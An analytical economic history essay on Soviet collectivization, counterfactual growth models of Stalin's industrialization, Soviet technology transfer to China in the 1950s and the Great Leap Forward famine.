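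There is no settled estimate of how many deaths the grain exports caused, but the quantities give some idea of their importance. A person living only on grain needs roughly 220 kilograms a year to get 2,000 calories a day, so the 1.36 million tonnes exported from the 1932 harvest would have fed about six million people for a year. Many of those who died had some food and needed only part of a ration, so this grain could have saved a great many of them if the government had sent it to the villages. The nearly 10 million tonnes shipped in 1930 and 1931 may have mattered more, because storing even part of it would have given the government a reserve when the harvests failed.

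Even at their peak in 1931, grain exports were less than a quarter of what the state collected. Most of the rest went to towns, the army and state stocks. Ending exports without lowering the delivery quotas would have left the villages just as short of grain, unless officials had returned the grain they didn't export. Procurement therefore explains more of the famine than exports do. But exports were one reason the quotas were so high, and in 1930 Stalin had tied grain exports to the new steel and engineering works.

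### Forced labour

In 1930 the government set up the Gulag, the administration of labour camps, to handle the peasants it was deporting and imprisoning. The number of people in the camps grew from fewer than 200,000 that year to 1.9 million in 1941. Most of them worked in mining and construction. Harrison argues that the camps grew because the government arrested people in waves for political reasons, rather than because of demand for labour, and that officials found work for the prisoners afterwards.

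The totals for the whole of Stalin's rule are much larger, because prisoners came and went. Zhuravskaya and colleagues count about 19.2 million sentences to camps, colonies and prisons between 1922 and 1952, including those of many ordinary criminals. Perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the prisoners served more than one sentence, so they appear more than once in the count. Nearly 1.6 million people died in the camps from 1930 on, and another 800,000 or more died soon after their release on medical grounds. The secret police also executed about 765,000 people in 1937 and 1938.

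Averages can hide losses like these. If a famine kills 5 per cent of the population and output falls by 3 per cent, output per head rises by about 2 per cent. Anyone comparing Soviet growth with an alternative therefore has to count the deaths separately.

### Allen's simulation of growth without collectivization

In *Farm to Factory* (2003), Allen asks whether Soviet industry could have grown as fast without collectivization. He runs his extended version of Feldman's model, which has about fifty equations, with different policies. The following estimates are of national output in 1939, in billions of 1937 rubles. Actual output was 201 billion in 1928 and 345 billion in 1939.

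| Share of producer goods put back into producer-goods industry | Collectivized farming | NEP continues | NEP farming replaced by a capitalist economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 270 | 285 | 241 |
| 0.12 | 294 | 304 | 253 |
| 0.17 | 322 | 324 | 269 |
| 0.23 | 365 | 348 | 290 |

The share in the left-hand column corresponds to Feldman's *g*. It was 0.07 in the 1920s, and Allen treats 0.23 as typical of the mid-1930s. In the capitalist case, firms stop hiring when another worker would add less to output than the wage. In the other two cases, firms have soft budgets, meaning the state covers their losses, and they keep hiring to meet output targets. A worker who is paid 100 rubles and adds 80 rubles of output loses the factory 20 rubles, but the country still gains the 80 if that worker would otherwise have produced nothing in the village.

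Allen starts with the least Soviet case and adds Soviet features one at a time. Raising the share from 0.07 to 0.23 in the capitalist economy increases 1939 output by 21 per cent. Soft budgets add another 20 per cent, and collectivization adds a further 5 per cent, or less than half a percentage point of growth a year over eleven years. He concludes that the government could have industrialized almost as fast while leaving peasants on their own farms, and that collectivization lowered consumption per head.

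The table supports collectivization even less than Allen's summary does. Collectivization raises output only at the highest share of heavy investment, and lowers it slightly at 0.17, which is close to Allen's average of 0.16 for 1929–34. The model also overestimates actual output in 1939 by nearly 6 per cent, which is more than the entire gain from collectivization in the model. The simulation of a continued NEP is closer to actual output, with an error of 1 per cent.

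The gain from collectivization also depends on an assumption about migration. Allen explains in the model's documentation that collectivization speeds growth by driving more peasants into the cities. If city dwellers consume 2.3 times as much as farmers, about 25 villagers in a thousand leave each year in the collectivized model, but only 10 or 11 under the NEP. Allen had no NEP data for a gap that wide, so he based the lower rate on his judgement that village life would have been more bearable than under collectivization.

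Allen acknowledges that he chose other assumptions to favour the NEP. He assumes that there is no famine, that farm output is 51 per cent higher than it actually was in 1933 and 16 per cent higher in 1939, and that peasants adopt tractors and industrial crops just as quickly. He also assumes that the government replaces the heavy tax on goods sold in shops with an equal tax on cash incomes, which shifts some of the burden from peasants to workers. It is uncertain whether the party could have collected such a tax while investing so heavily, because peasants were already withholding grain in 1927.

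The model leaves out foreign trade. Allen considered an export strategy unpromising in the 1930s, when wheat prices had collapsed, and assumed that the country made all its capital goods itself. He concluded that developing a domestic machine industry was "a viable source of new capital equipment" and that exporting wheat to buy machines was not necessary for rapid growth. The simulation cannot establish this, because the Soviet Union had bought many foreign machines by 1932 and the model treats them as if Soviet factories had made them.

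Allen's model also includes the benefit of foreign designs without measuring it separately. Allen makes productivity rise with the capital stock, reasonably assuming that new factories use better techniques. In the model, doubling the capital outside farming raises output by about 19 per cent beyond what the extra capital and labour would produce alone. The factories at Stalingrad and Gorky used American techniques. An economy without any outside supplier would have had to invent them, and the model does not estimate how much more slowly it would have grown.

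### Cheremukhin and colleagues on distortions

Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski use a simpler model with only two sectors, farming and everything else. They begin with an economy in which workers and capital move freely to wherever they produce most, and then measure how far Russia departed from it. They call each gap a wedge. Guriev gives an example in an interview, Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, where he notes that urban wages were about twice rural wages between 1885 and 1913. With no barriers, villagers would have moved to the cities until the two wages were equal. In the paper's notation,

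1 + labour wedge = urban wage / rural wage

so a ratio of 2 gives a labour wedge of 1. It has the same effect as a tax that takes half of the urban wage from anyone who moves.

A wedge measures the size of a barrier without identifying it. Urban wages, for example, could have stayed high because villages made it hard for members to leave or because few people had factory skills. Another wedge is the ratio of what consumers would have paid for food to what the state paid peasants. If the state paid 5 rubles for a sack of grain that townspeople valued at 15, the wedge would be 3. Because Soviet planners set wages and prices, the researchers used quantities to calculate the wedges that a market economy would have needed to produce the same output and employment.

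They then projected the tsarist wedges and productivity trends forward and compared the result with the Soviet economy. In the 2013 working paper's estimates, Stalin's policies left the average consumer worse off in 1928–40 by the equivalent of 24 per cent of consumption, but people born in 1940 gained the equivalent of 16 per cent over their lifetimes. Falling productivity caused most of the early loss. Between 1928 and the low points of 1932 and 1933, total factor productivity fell by 19 per cent in farming and 33 per cent elsewhere. The later gain came because workers and capital moved out of farming more easily than they had in the tsarist economy.

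According to a footnote, 14 points of the 24 per cent are due to the small capital stock the country had in 1928, after world war, revolution and civil war. That leaves about 10 points for Stalin's policies. The 16 per cent gain is hypothetical, because it assumes the Second World War never happened.

For a consumer starting in 1928 and living indefinitely, the early loss and later gain add up to a net loss of only 1 per cent. This total depends heavily on how much people value the future. For example, if each year counts 4 per cent less than the year before, the period 1928–40 has about two fifths of the total weight and the net effect is a small loss. At 3 per cent, it is a small gain. None of these figures include the people who died in the famine or the camps, because the average consumer in the model is always alive. The researchers therefore describe their estimate as a lower bound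 on the losses.

These welfare figures come from the working paper. The published version, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2017), compares output per head instead. It identifies monopoly power and barriers to new firms as the main reasons tsarist Russia failed to industrialize, and finds that Soviet policy reduced those obstacles but lowered productivity in both sectors. The working paper linked the labour wedge to villages' communal ownership of land, but the published version finds no evidence that such institutions were an important barrier.

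In Guriev's summary of the published result, Soviet output only slightly exceeded the tsarist trend. He adds that without monopoly power and entry barriers, the tsarist economy would have had about 50 per cent more output per head in 1940 than the Soviet Union did. This shows how much those barriers reduced output in the model, but nobody knows whether a tsarist government would have removed them.

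The treatment of trade is again a weak point. Cheremukhin and colleagues take exports and export prices as given and require trade to balance every year, although Soviet trade did not balance in the early 1930s. The model also combines machines with all other non-farm goods, so it cannot show how a shortage of foreign lathes would have affected Soviet factories.

The Depression makes the tsarist projection doubtful too. Tsarist Russia exported about a tenth of its farm output, and Allen argues that its growth before 1913 relied on rising wheat prices. When those prices collapsed between the wars, Australia's economy stagnated and Argentina's declined. He thinks a capitalist Russia would probably have done as badly, which would make Stalin's record look better. Cheremukhin and colleagues point to Japan, which started from a similar level and raised its industrial productivity quickly between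 the wars. They calculate that a person born in Japan in 1928 was about 31 per cent better off than one born in the Soviet Union. Allen also admires Japan's growth but attributes it to reforms the tsars would never have attempted.

### Comparing Russia with other countries

Fernández Salguero tries to do without a detailed model of the economy. One of his methods, synthetic control, uses a weighted average of other countries whose growth before 1928 resembles Russia's. The later growth of that average serves as an estimate of how Russia would have grown without Stalin's policies. In the main version, Italy has a weight of 33 per cent, Sweden 17, Germany 12 and Britain 11, with smaller weights for other countries.

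All the statistical methods he reports put Russian output per head in 1940 above the estimated alternative, by 42 to 128 per cent. Most of them fit Russian growth before 1928 poorly, and the one with by far the best fit gives 77 per cent. The gap remains large when any one comparison country is removed from the mixture, so the result does not depend on a single odd choice such as Fascist Italy.

He estimates growth under a continued NEP separately, without using data from other countries. He uses Russia's growth trend from 1900–13, about 1.4 per cent a year, because recovery from the civil war raised growth in the 1920s. He estimates that output per head in 1928 was some 21 per cent below the level this trend implied, and has about a fifth of the remaining gap closing each year. With output per head set at 100 in 1928, his median estimate for 1940 is 146, with a 10–90 per cent range of 126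 to 171. Actual Russian output per head reached about 204.

The result is weaker for the Soviet Union as a whole. Fernández Salguero compares actual growth with a demanding standard, the 90th percentile of his plausible alternatives. In 1940 Russia is 2 or 8 per cent above it, depending on the data source, but the whole Soviet territory is 19 per cent below. The wider territory is the fairer test, though its figures may be less reliable, because Stalin's policies applied to the entire country and Ukraine and Kazakhstan suffered some of the worst of the famine.

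To check whether the Russian result could be due to chance, he ran a placebo test, applying the same method to eight other countries as if each had adopted Stalin's policies in 1928. Russia had the largest effect of the nine, which would happen by chance one time in nine, giving a *p*-value of 0.111. This is the lowest value possible with only eight comparison countries. The test therefore could not have met the usual standard of 0.05, and its failure to do so is little evidence about whether the effect is real.

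The tests with false starting dates are more worrying for the method. When Fernández Salguero set the start of the new policies at 1921, he found an "effect" of 115 per cent by 1928, before Stalin's programme existed. This counted recovery as the effect of a policy. A false start in 1926 gave less than 4 per cent, which suggests that the problem had become small by the time the real policies began. Korolev also used synthetic control, to estimate what would have happened without the 1917 revolution. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that the estimated output for Russia is generally below actual Soviet output in the 1930s, although the results vary with the specification.

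Neither of Fernández Salguero's alternatives accounts well for foreign trade. Italy, Germany and Britain lived through the Depression, so their mixture includes some of its effects, but they were industrial countries that imported food, while Russia exported grain and might have suffered more. The NEP path includes no Depression and assumes that growth returns to the pre-1914 trend, which Allen attributes partly to rising wheat prices. Both problems could make the alternatives too favourable and so understate what Stalin's policies added to output.

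### Why the estimates for the NEP differ

All three studies consider a continued NEP, but their estimates differ widely. Allen's version, with heavy investment, produces 1 per cent more in 1939 than the Soviet economy actually did. Fernández Salguero's median path puts output per head in 1940 at 28 per cent below the actual Russian level. In the working paper by Cheremukhin and colleagues, the outcome depends on productivity growth. If productivity grows by 0.5 per cent a year, as under the tsars, the NEP economy is ahead of the actual one at first but loses its lead by the end of the 1930s. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, as in Japan, the NEP economy finishes far ahead. Over twelve years, the faster rate makes the economy about 19 per cent more productive than the slower rate would.

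Much of the disagreement is about what an NEP government would have done. Allen assumes it would have built heavy industry as energetically as Stalin did, but without collectivizing agriculture, while Fernández Salguero assumes the economy would have recovered and then grown at its old pace. Fernández Salguero's estimate is therefore better evidence that fast growth needed an investment drive than that it needed collectivization. Guriev says that his work and Allen's both find that a continued NEP would have substantially outperformed the actual economy, but Allen's results support this for consumption and not for output.

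None of these studies makes a strong case that collectivization was economically necessary. Its supposed benefit is a few per cent of output in one simulation, and that gain disappears under slightly different assumptions. The case for heavy investment is much stronger, although none of the studies separates the contribution of domestic machines from that of imported ones. An NEP government might have been able to import more machines, since it would have had a larger harvest and more animals, but it would have been selling its grain into the same collapsing market.

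## Soviet-supplied factories in China, 1950–1960

China's first five-year plan (1953–57) also began with foreign plants, supplied by the Soviet Union. The new government wanted modern heavy industry but lacked the engineers to design it. The two countries signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950, and over the next decade the Soviet Union agreed to equip about 300 factories, mines and power stations.

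### The 156 projects

Histories of the programme usually call it the 156 projects, after the total from three early agreements. According to the CIA's *Economic Relations in the Sino-Soviet Alliance* (1960), the Soviet Union promised to equip 50 projects in February 1950, 91 more in September 1953 and 15 in October 1954. Three later agreements brought the total to 336, which the Chinese reduced to 291 by merging some. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) counts 139 civilian projects that went ahead under the agreements signed up to 1957.

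Of the 139 projects, 32 were in electricity, 30 in machinery, 28 in coal and 20 in steel. Only two were in light industry. Most were groups of factories, with an average of almost nine plants and 40,000 workers each. Giorcelli and Li write that steel received 45 per cent of the investment, but the average investments they report for the 20 steel projects and for all 139 imply about 19 per cent.

Each project was meant to reproduce existing Soviet factories. Soviet specialists surveyed the geology, helped choose the site and directed construction. Design institutes supplied the blueprints, and Soviet factories made the machines. Other experts, who were supposed to stay for about three years, trained the engineers, supervisors and skilled technicians. Their classes covered mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as planning, quality control and the operation of particular machines. Soviet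 foreign ministry records list 5,092 technical personnel in China between 1952 and 1959, while the CIA counted about 11,000 by late 1959. Giorcelli and Li do not consider any total reliable.

The Soviet-supplied projects were valued at a total of 20.2 billion yuan in 1955 prices, equal to 46 per cent of China's national output in 1949, though China spread the spending over many years. Soviet equipment was expected to account for 45 per cent of planned investment in the average project and 63 per cent in the average steel project. The CIA's figures suggest a lower share. The agency valued the equipment and technical help promised for the first 156 projects at $1.4 billion, or 5.6 billion yuan at the exchange rate it used, which is about 28 per cent of the 20.2 billion.

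Both estimates are well above the Soviet peak, when imports supplied 12 to 14 per cent of investment. But the Soviet figure covers the whole economy, while the Chinese estimates cover only projects with a foreign supplier.

China also bought machines outside these projects. Its machinery imports rose from $181 million in 1952 to $873 million in 1959, according to the CIA's *Peoples Republic of China* (1975). Over the 1950s, about half of its imported machinery came from the Soviet Union and about 40 per cent from Eastern Europe. China traded little with the West, but it could import almost any machine that Soviet or East European factories were able to make.

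### Paying for the machines

The Soviet Union gave China no grants for the projects. It lent about $1.3 billion in all, but only $430 million was for economic development, and most of the rest paid for weapons. The first development loan, in 1950, was for $300 million at 1 per cent interest, a tenth of what China had asked for.

China therefore paid for most of its imports with exports, mainly farm products, industrial raw materials and semi-processed goods. The CIA gives these figures for China's trade with the Soviet Union, in millions of dollars.

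| Year | Exports | Imports | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 474 | 696 | −222 |
| 1954 | 575 | 700 | −125 |
| 1955 | 636 | 1,069 | −433 |
| 1956 | 745 | 715 | +30 |
| 1957 | 743 | 547 | +196 |
| 1958 | 881 | 634 | +247 |
| 1959 | 1,100 | 950 | +150 |

China's exports covered 85 per cent of its imports over the five-year plan. By the end of 1955 it had used almost all its credit and had to start running surpluses to repay it. Imports from the Soviet Union fell by half in two years, much as Soviet imports had fallen after 1931. Soviet exports had collapsed with world prices, but China's kept growing, so China could begin repaying its loans and still increase imports again in 1958 and 1959.

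### The Luoyang tractor works

The No. 1 Tractor Plant at Luoyang, in the central province of Henan, was one of the 156 projects. *City of Red Tractors* (Khasnulina 2023) reconstructs its history from contracts in Russian and Ukrainian archives and from interviews with workers. In 1953 the Soviet and Chinese machine-building ministries signed a contract for a factory to make 15,000 tractors a year.

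Harbin, in the north-east, offered the best conditions for a tractor factory. Farms there were collectivizing early and would need tractors, and transport would be cheap. But Harbin was close to the border, and the Korean War had only just ended. The Soviet experts preferred Zhengzhou, a large city with better facilities. Chinese officials chose Luoyang, which had almost no modern industry, because the surrounding mountains would protect the factory in a war. They put a bearing factory and a mining machinery factory beside it so that the new district could meet more of its own needs.

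More than 30 Soviet organizations worked on the Luoyang tractor plant. A design institute in Kharkiv led the work and finished the plans at the end of 1954. It copied several parts of Kharkiv's tractor factory, which had begun with American designs in the early 1930s. The Luoyang plant was to make the DT-54, a tracked tractor that Soviet engineers had developed themselves. Soviet factories had produced it since 1949 and were making about 51,000 a year by 1950, so its faults were well known and mechanics could repair it easily. But it was too heavy for rice fields, so it was useful only in the wheat-growing provinces. The Soviet Union had made a similar mistake with the Fordson, which was too light for much Russian soil.

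Workers began training long before the plant opened. In 1955 the ministry sent more than 100 of them to Changchun, the site of China's new First Automobile Works, to learn Russian and train for assembly-line work. Between 1956 and 1958, 131 trainees spent a year at the Kharkiv factory, each with an individual programme and supervisor. The Stalingrad tractor plant, designed to produce more than three times as many tractors, had sent only 36 people abroad.

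The Luoyang factory made its first tractor in 1958, five years after the contract. The tractor was an exact copy of the DT-54, renamed "The East is Red". Stalingrad had started much faster, opening 18 months after the government ordered its redesign. A first tractor is weak evidence of a working factory, since Stalingrad's first ones were handmade, and Khasnulina does not track Luoyang's later output. She reports that electricity was scarce until at least the 1970s, and that the factory's large electric furnaces used so much power that most employees started out on the night shift.

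### Industrial growth during the plan

China's State Statistical Bureau reported that the gross value of industrial output rose by 128 per cent between 1952 and 1957, or 18 per cent a year. This was slightly faster than the official Soviet rate for 1928–37, and the Chinese figure has some of the same weaknesses. Gross value includes the same steel twice, once when it leaves the steelworks and again as part of a tractor, so it can rise faster than the value that industry adds.

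The CIA's 1960 report gives a higher average for industrial growth of 24 per cent a year for 1951–59. If industry grew by 18 per cent a year during the first plan, it must have grown by about 32 per cent a year in the other four years to reach that average. Recovery from the civil war raised growth in 1951 and 1952, and officials exaggerated output in 1958 and 1959, so the 18 per cent rate is the better guide to what the plan achieved.

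The new Soviet-equipped plants can explain only part of that growth. The average project started in 1955 and was not due to receive its Soviet machinery until late 1957, and deliveries usually ran late. Much of the extra output before 1958 must have come from older factories and from the minority of projects that Soviet engineers finished early or built on existing sites. The steelworks at Anshan, for example, dated from the Japanese occupation of Manchuria, though Soviet troops had removed much of the region's machinery in 1945 and 1946. The new plants contributed more to growth after the plan ended. The CIA estimated in 1960 that about half of the 291 projects were fully or partly in operation.

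### The withdrawal of July 1960

By the late 1950s the Soviet and Chinese governments were quarrelling over ideology, foreign policy and China's new economic programme, and in July 1960 Moscow recalled its experts. *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, gives Moscow's reasons. The embassy complained that Chinese officials were pressing political pamphlets on the experts, ignoring their advice and burning their technical recommendations. It also pointed out that Moscow had offered to withdraw the experts in 1957 and 1958, and that China had asked both times for them to stay.

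The Soviet Union withdrew all 1,390 experts, tore up 343 contracts and ended 257 scientific and technical cooperation projects, according to the Chinese account published in People's Daily in December 1963 and quoted in Spengler (1975), *Der Abzug der sowjetischen Berater und die Neuorientierung der Wissenschaftspolitik*. According to another People's Daily statement, quoted by Taiwan Today, Moscow gave a month's notice and stopped supplying many important items of equipment. The 1,390 were only those still in China, and many others had finished their work and left in earlier years. In September the CIA still believed that some Soviet experts held essential posts, so the withdrawal may have been less complete than the Chinese account claims, or the CIA's information may have been out of date.

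According to Spengler, China had finished 154 of the 336 plants by then. These figures make the interruption look larger than it was, because 125 of the 336 were agreed only in 1958 and 1959, with construction due to continue until 1967. But the unfinished plants were in serious difficulty, because the experts took the operating instructions and construction drawings home, and Chinese engineers often could not build the missing machines without these documents.

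China had more engineers than in 1950. According to official figures that Spengler reproduces, the number of engineering students rose from about 30,000 in 1949–50 to 178,000 in 1957–58. But few of the engineers had much experience, and in 1957 fewer than 35 per cent of the technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school. Results varied widely between plants, depending on what had arrived before July 1960.

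The steel plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to get a copy of a blast furnace plant at the Red October works in Stalingrad. When the furnaces ran late, Chinese engineers started all three plants with old electric furnaces from the coastal city of Qingdao. The Soviet Union shipped the new furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan. The Soviet instructors first had to learn to operate the new design, then wait for their translators to learn Chinese. They reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but the Soviet Union recalled them before they could go to Tangshan.

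Gardner Clark, an American specialist on the steel industry, visited the steel plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan in the early 1960s. At Baotou he found systematic quality control and good steel. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers copied Soviet designs without understanding them and had to scrap an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan was still using its old furnaces.

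### Machines with and without training

Giorcelli and Li apply the same comparison to 304 plants in the 20 steel projects. By the break, 98 had received both Soviet machinery and Soviet training, 91 had received only the machinery, and 115 had received neither. All 304 had started production with old Chinese equipment while they waited for Soviet machinery. Giorcelli and Li followed the plants to 2000 using annual reports that the Steel Association compiled for the government, which record each plant's output, materials, machines and workers. They also used ministry records of when plants adopted new processes.

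The plants whose deliveries failed are a better comparison group than ordinary factories, because planners do not choose factories at random. If a government sends its best machines to the most promising sites, which would probably have done well anyway, a comparison with ordinary factories would exaggerate the benefit of the machines. The government had promised similar help to all 304 plants, and fires, floods, railway accidents and slow translators helped determine which of them received it before 1960. If those delays were unrelated to a plant's prospects, the 115 plants that received nothing show roughly how the others would have developed without Soviet help.

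Giorcelli and Li measure how each plant's output changed from the year before its actual or planned transfer, after removing changes common to all plants in a given year. They also estimate total factor productivity, measuring output in tonnes and counting materials among the inputs. The table shows the differences in per cent.

| Comparison | Output | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery only, against neither, at the peak | 12.0 (year 7) | 7.0 (year 6) |
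| Machinery only, against neither, after 20 years | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Machinery and training, against machinery only, after 2 years | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Machinery and training, against machinery only, after 20 years | 19.1 | about 20 |
| Machinery and training, against machinery only, after 40 years | 48.7 | 46.4 |

Soviet machinery alone gave a plant an advantage that disappeared after several years, while adding training produced a gain that kept growing long after the instructors had left. No plant received training without machinery, so the study cannot show how much Chinese engineers could have achieved with Soviet instruction and Chinese machines.

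Much of the early gain came from ordinary factory practice. Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time to test the chemistry of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was spoiled. After five years, plants that received training as well as machinery scrapped 7 per cent less output than plants that received only machinery, and after 20 years they scrapped 16 per cent less. The plants with training also did more of their maintenance before machines broke down, lost fewer hours to stoppages and used less coke per tonne of iron. Poor maintenance had been one cause of the breakdowns at Stalingrad.

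The later gain came from replacing the Soviet equipment, which was obsolete by the late 1960s because steelmakers elsewhere had adopted two better processes. One blows oxygen through molten pig iron to remove carbon, and the other casts steel continuously into slabs instead of pouring it into separate moulds. Twenty years after the transfer, plants that had received training were 65 percentage points more likely than plants with machinery alone to use the oxygen process, and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. Plants with machinery alone were no more likely to use either process than plants that had received nothing.

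According to historical records that Giorcelli and Li cite, the trained plants developed the oxygen process themselves, when China had little contact with foreign steelmakers. The Soviet courses had encouraged the plants to set up research laboratories, and the plants also ran their own schools for technicians. They could pay for some of this from the small share of profits that the state let them keep. According to the Anshan steelworks' own chronicle, developing and introducing the oxygen process cost 26 million yuan, and producing a continuous casting furnace cost 44 million. The average plant in the study kept 8 to 18 million yuan a year, so it would have needed four to nine years of retained profits to pay for both.

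### How far to trust the comparison

Several biases could make training look more valuable than it was. Among the three furnace plants, the Soviet instructors went to Baotou before Tangshan. If officials chose that order because Baotou mattered more, the government may have favoured it in other ways. Giorcelli and Li find little sign of this across the 304 plants. The three groups had almost the same planned delivery dates, were about equally far from coal, and later received similar inputs, production targets and government loans. The results also change little when Manchuria, where some plants had inherited Japanese buildings and skills, is left out.

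Giorcelli and Li also find no difference in the groups' growth rates in the five years before the transfer. This test may be weak, because most of the plants were new. The average steel project began in 1955 and its machinery was due in 1957, so many plants can have had only a few years of production to compare. Output was also surprisingly similar among the plants in each group. Its standard deviation was only 3 to 4 per cent of the average, although the plants were copies of 14 different Soviet works. Giorcelli and Li attribute this to the old Chinese equipment that all the plants used at first, but it could also mean that the plants' output reports were less precise than they look.

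One table in the study gives average output before the transfer as about 600 million tonnes per plant, more than the whole world then produced in a year. The units must be wrong. The error would not affect the percentage differences if it is the same for every plant, but it is a reason for caution about the absolute figures.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Anshan sent skilled workers to new plants elsewhere, and any who reached the comparison plants would have narrowed the gap. Managers had reasons to exaggerate their output, but after 1960 the government had little wish to credit the Soviet Union with China's success. The evidence that training mattered is stronger than the evidence for any exact estimate of its effect, especially the 40-year estimate, which covers two decades of market reforms.

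The same pattern held across all the industries in the 156 projects. Firms that received both machinery and training added 42 per cent more value in 1985 than firms that received machinery alone, and machinery alone again made no clear difference. Training also helped factories that were never due to receive Soviet help. Among 684 plants built to supply the steelworks or use their products, those linked to a steelworks with Soviet training produced about 20 per cent more than those linked to one with only Soviet machines. Giorcelli and Li suggest that this was partly because the trained steelworks also taught engineers and technicians from neighbouring plants.

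## The Great Leap Forward, 1958–1962

In 1958, with many of its Soviet-supplied plants still unfinished, the Chinese government tried to industrialize faster by using mass labour where it lacked machines. The Great Leap Forward began on 1 January with an editorial in the People's Daily that called on China to catch up with Britain in fifteen years and the United States in twenty to thirty. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that the government raised investment from 25 per cent of national income in 1957 to 44 per cent in 1959, and put most of it into heavy industry. The first Soviet plan would have needed a similar share to meet its targets.

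### Labour in place of machines

In August 1958 the Politburo decided to double steel output within the year, to 10.7 million tonnes, according to FOTOE's *Mass Steelmaking Movement*. A photograph in MoMA's *The Great Leap Forward, China, 1958* shows workers at a Wuhan steel mill using baskets to finish an automated blast furnace, because China was short of heavy construction machinery.

To move so many people out of farming, the government merged farm cooperatives into about 26,500 people's communes, each with thousands of households. Commune officials could send labourers from the fields to construction sites, and opened communal kitchens that served free meals. In the winter of 1957–58 the government had already put more than 100 million peasants to work on irrigation, land reclamation and small furnaces. During 1958 it also recruited 16.4 million villagers to work in the cities, about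 twice the number of industrial workers in 1957.

Villagers built the furnaces from mud and brick, fuelled them with wood and coal, and used them to melt scrap. This added little to the country's metal supply because it mostly recycled existing metal. MacroPolo (2018) estimates that about 100 million people, 40 per cent of the labour force, worked at making steel, compared with fewer than four million before the Leap. It dates this effort to 1959, but according to *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* (Wagner 2011), the mass campaign lasted only a few months at the end of 1958.

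Wagner calls the mass campaign an almost total failure but thinks small industrial plants mattered much more. These plants used proven traditional furnaces or scaled-down modern ones and made 4 million tonnes of pig iron in 1958. China could therefore make iron with little modern equipment if the workers knew the process.

The following table uses data from An and colleagues. The steel figures cover 25 provinces and leave out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Tibet and Xinjiang.

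| Year | Steel and iron, million tonnes | Farm workers, million | Grain harvest, million tonnes | Grain taken by the state, million tonnes | Grain left per villager, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 4.8 | 193 | 195 | 46 | 273 |
| 1958 | 7.6 | 155 | 200 | 52 | 268 |
| 1959 | 11.7 | 163 | 170 | 64 | 193 |
| 1960 | 15.7 | 170 | 143 | 47 | 182 |
| 1961 | 7.8 | 197 | 148 | 37 | 209 |
| 1962 | 6.0 | 213 | 160 | 32 | 229 |

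The 1958 quota was twice the previous year's output, so national output must have been about 5.35 million tonnes in 1957. If the 25 provinces' share of the total was the same in both years, the country made about 8.5 million tonnes in 1958, a fifth below the quota. MacroPolo reports that much of the steel from the makeshift furnaces was unusable in industry, but gives no percentage. The government conceded that the village metal was good enough only for "rural requirements".

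Steel output halved in 1961, and by 1962 it was 62 per cent below its 1960 peak. The Soviet experts had left in July 1960, and the government was sending workers back to the farms. Steel output in the 25 provinces did not return to its 1960 peak until 1970.

### How the harvest failed

Between 1957 and 1958 the number of farm workers fell by 38 million, or a fifth, and those who left were probably the most productive. Some of the 1958 crop rotted in the fields. A former commune official in Henan recalled it as a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest. Peasants also got rid of draught animals because they feared the communes would take the animals without fair compensation, and by 1958 the country had 10 million fewer than in 1956.

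Local officials competed to report the largest yields. The government first forecast a 1958 harvest of 525 million tonnes and then announced 375 million, almost twice the 1957 figure. It lowered this to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million in 1979. An and colleagues estimate that the 1979 figure is still about 6 per cent too high. But at the time, leaders worried about where to store the grain. The head of state, Liu Shaoqi, envisaged growing grain on only a third of the arable land, and by 1959 the area sown to grain had fallen by 13 per cent.

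The false reports also led the state to take too much grain. In 1959 it took 64 million tonnes, 38 per cent of the actual harvest. The government still believed that the 1958 harvest had been 250 million tonnes. Out of a harvest that size, 64 million tonnes would have been 26 per cent, the same share the state had taken in 1958. In Guangshan county, Henan, officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the real one was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, less than a third of the reported harvest but 85 per cent of the real one. When they could collect only 62,500 tonnes, they accused the peasants of hiding the rest and began a brutal campaign to find it.

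Hungry peasants then grew less food. An and colleagues treat a farm worker's strength as a kind of capital that food builds up and that mostly wears out within a year. They estimate that if villages keep 10 per cent less grain than average, the next harvest falls by about 4 per cent. Applied to the national figures, their estimates imply that hunger alone reduced the 1960 harvest by about a tenth, compared with an actual fall of 16 per cent.

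Industry depended on the same grain. In the model that An and colleagues use to explain the government's policy, nine farm workers produce enough surplus to supply one industrial worker with food and materials. If each farm worker's surplus falls by a fifth, supplying one industrial worker takes just over eleven farm workers, and industry's share of the workforce must fall from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. From 1960 the government sent tens of millions of people back to the countryside.

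### Dividing up the fall in grain output

An and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributed to the decline in grain harvests between 1957 and 1960. They based their estimates on harvests in 17 provinces from 1956 to 1977, relating each harvest to the land, labour, equipment and fertilizer available, the weather, the grain villagers had kept from earlier harvests, and the spread of communal kitchens.

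| Cause | Share of the decline, per cent |
|---|---|
| Too little food left for farm workers | 51.7 |
| Labour, land and equipment diverted from grain | 28.6 |
| Communal kitchens and other radical policies | 17.5 |
| Bad weather | 16.2 |
| More fertilizer and irrigation | −15.8 |

These shares add up to 98 per cent, although the same table in the paper gives 91 per cent as the total the model explains. In the 2005 version, *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attribute 61 per cent of the decline to diverted resources and excessive procurement together, down from 80 per cent in the 2001 version. In both versions, these two policies account for most of the decline, but the exact split is uncertain.

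Diverted labour is the hardest part to measure. The provincial data show the rural workforce shrinking by only 3 per cent between 1957 and 1960, compared with 12 per cent in the national figures, probably because the provincial data count villagers who were tending furnaces or digging canals as rural workers. An and colleagues therefore use steel output to indicate how many workers had left the fields, and steel output accounts for almost half of their estimate for diverted resources. But a province could also have raised its steel output by expanding a large modern works, which would have taken few people from the harvest.

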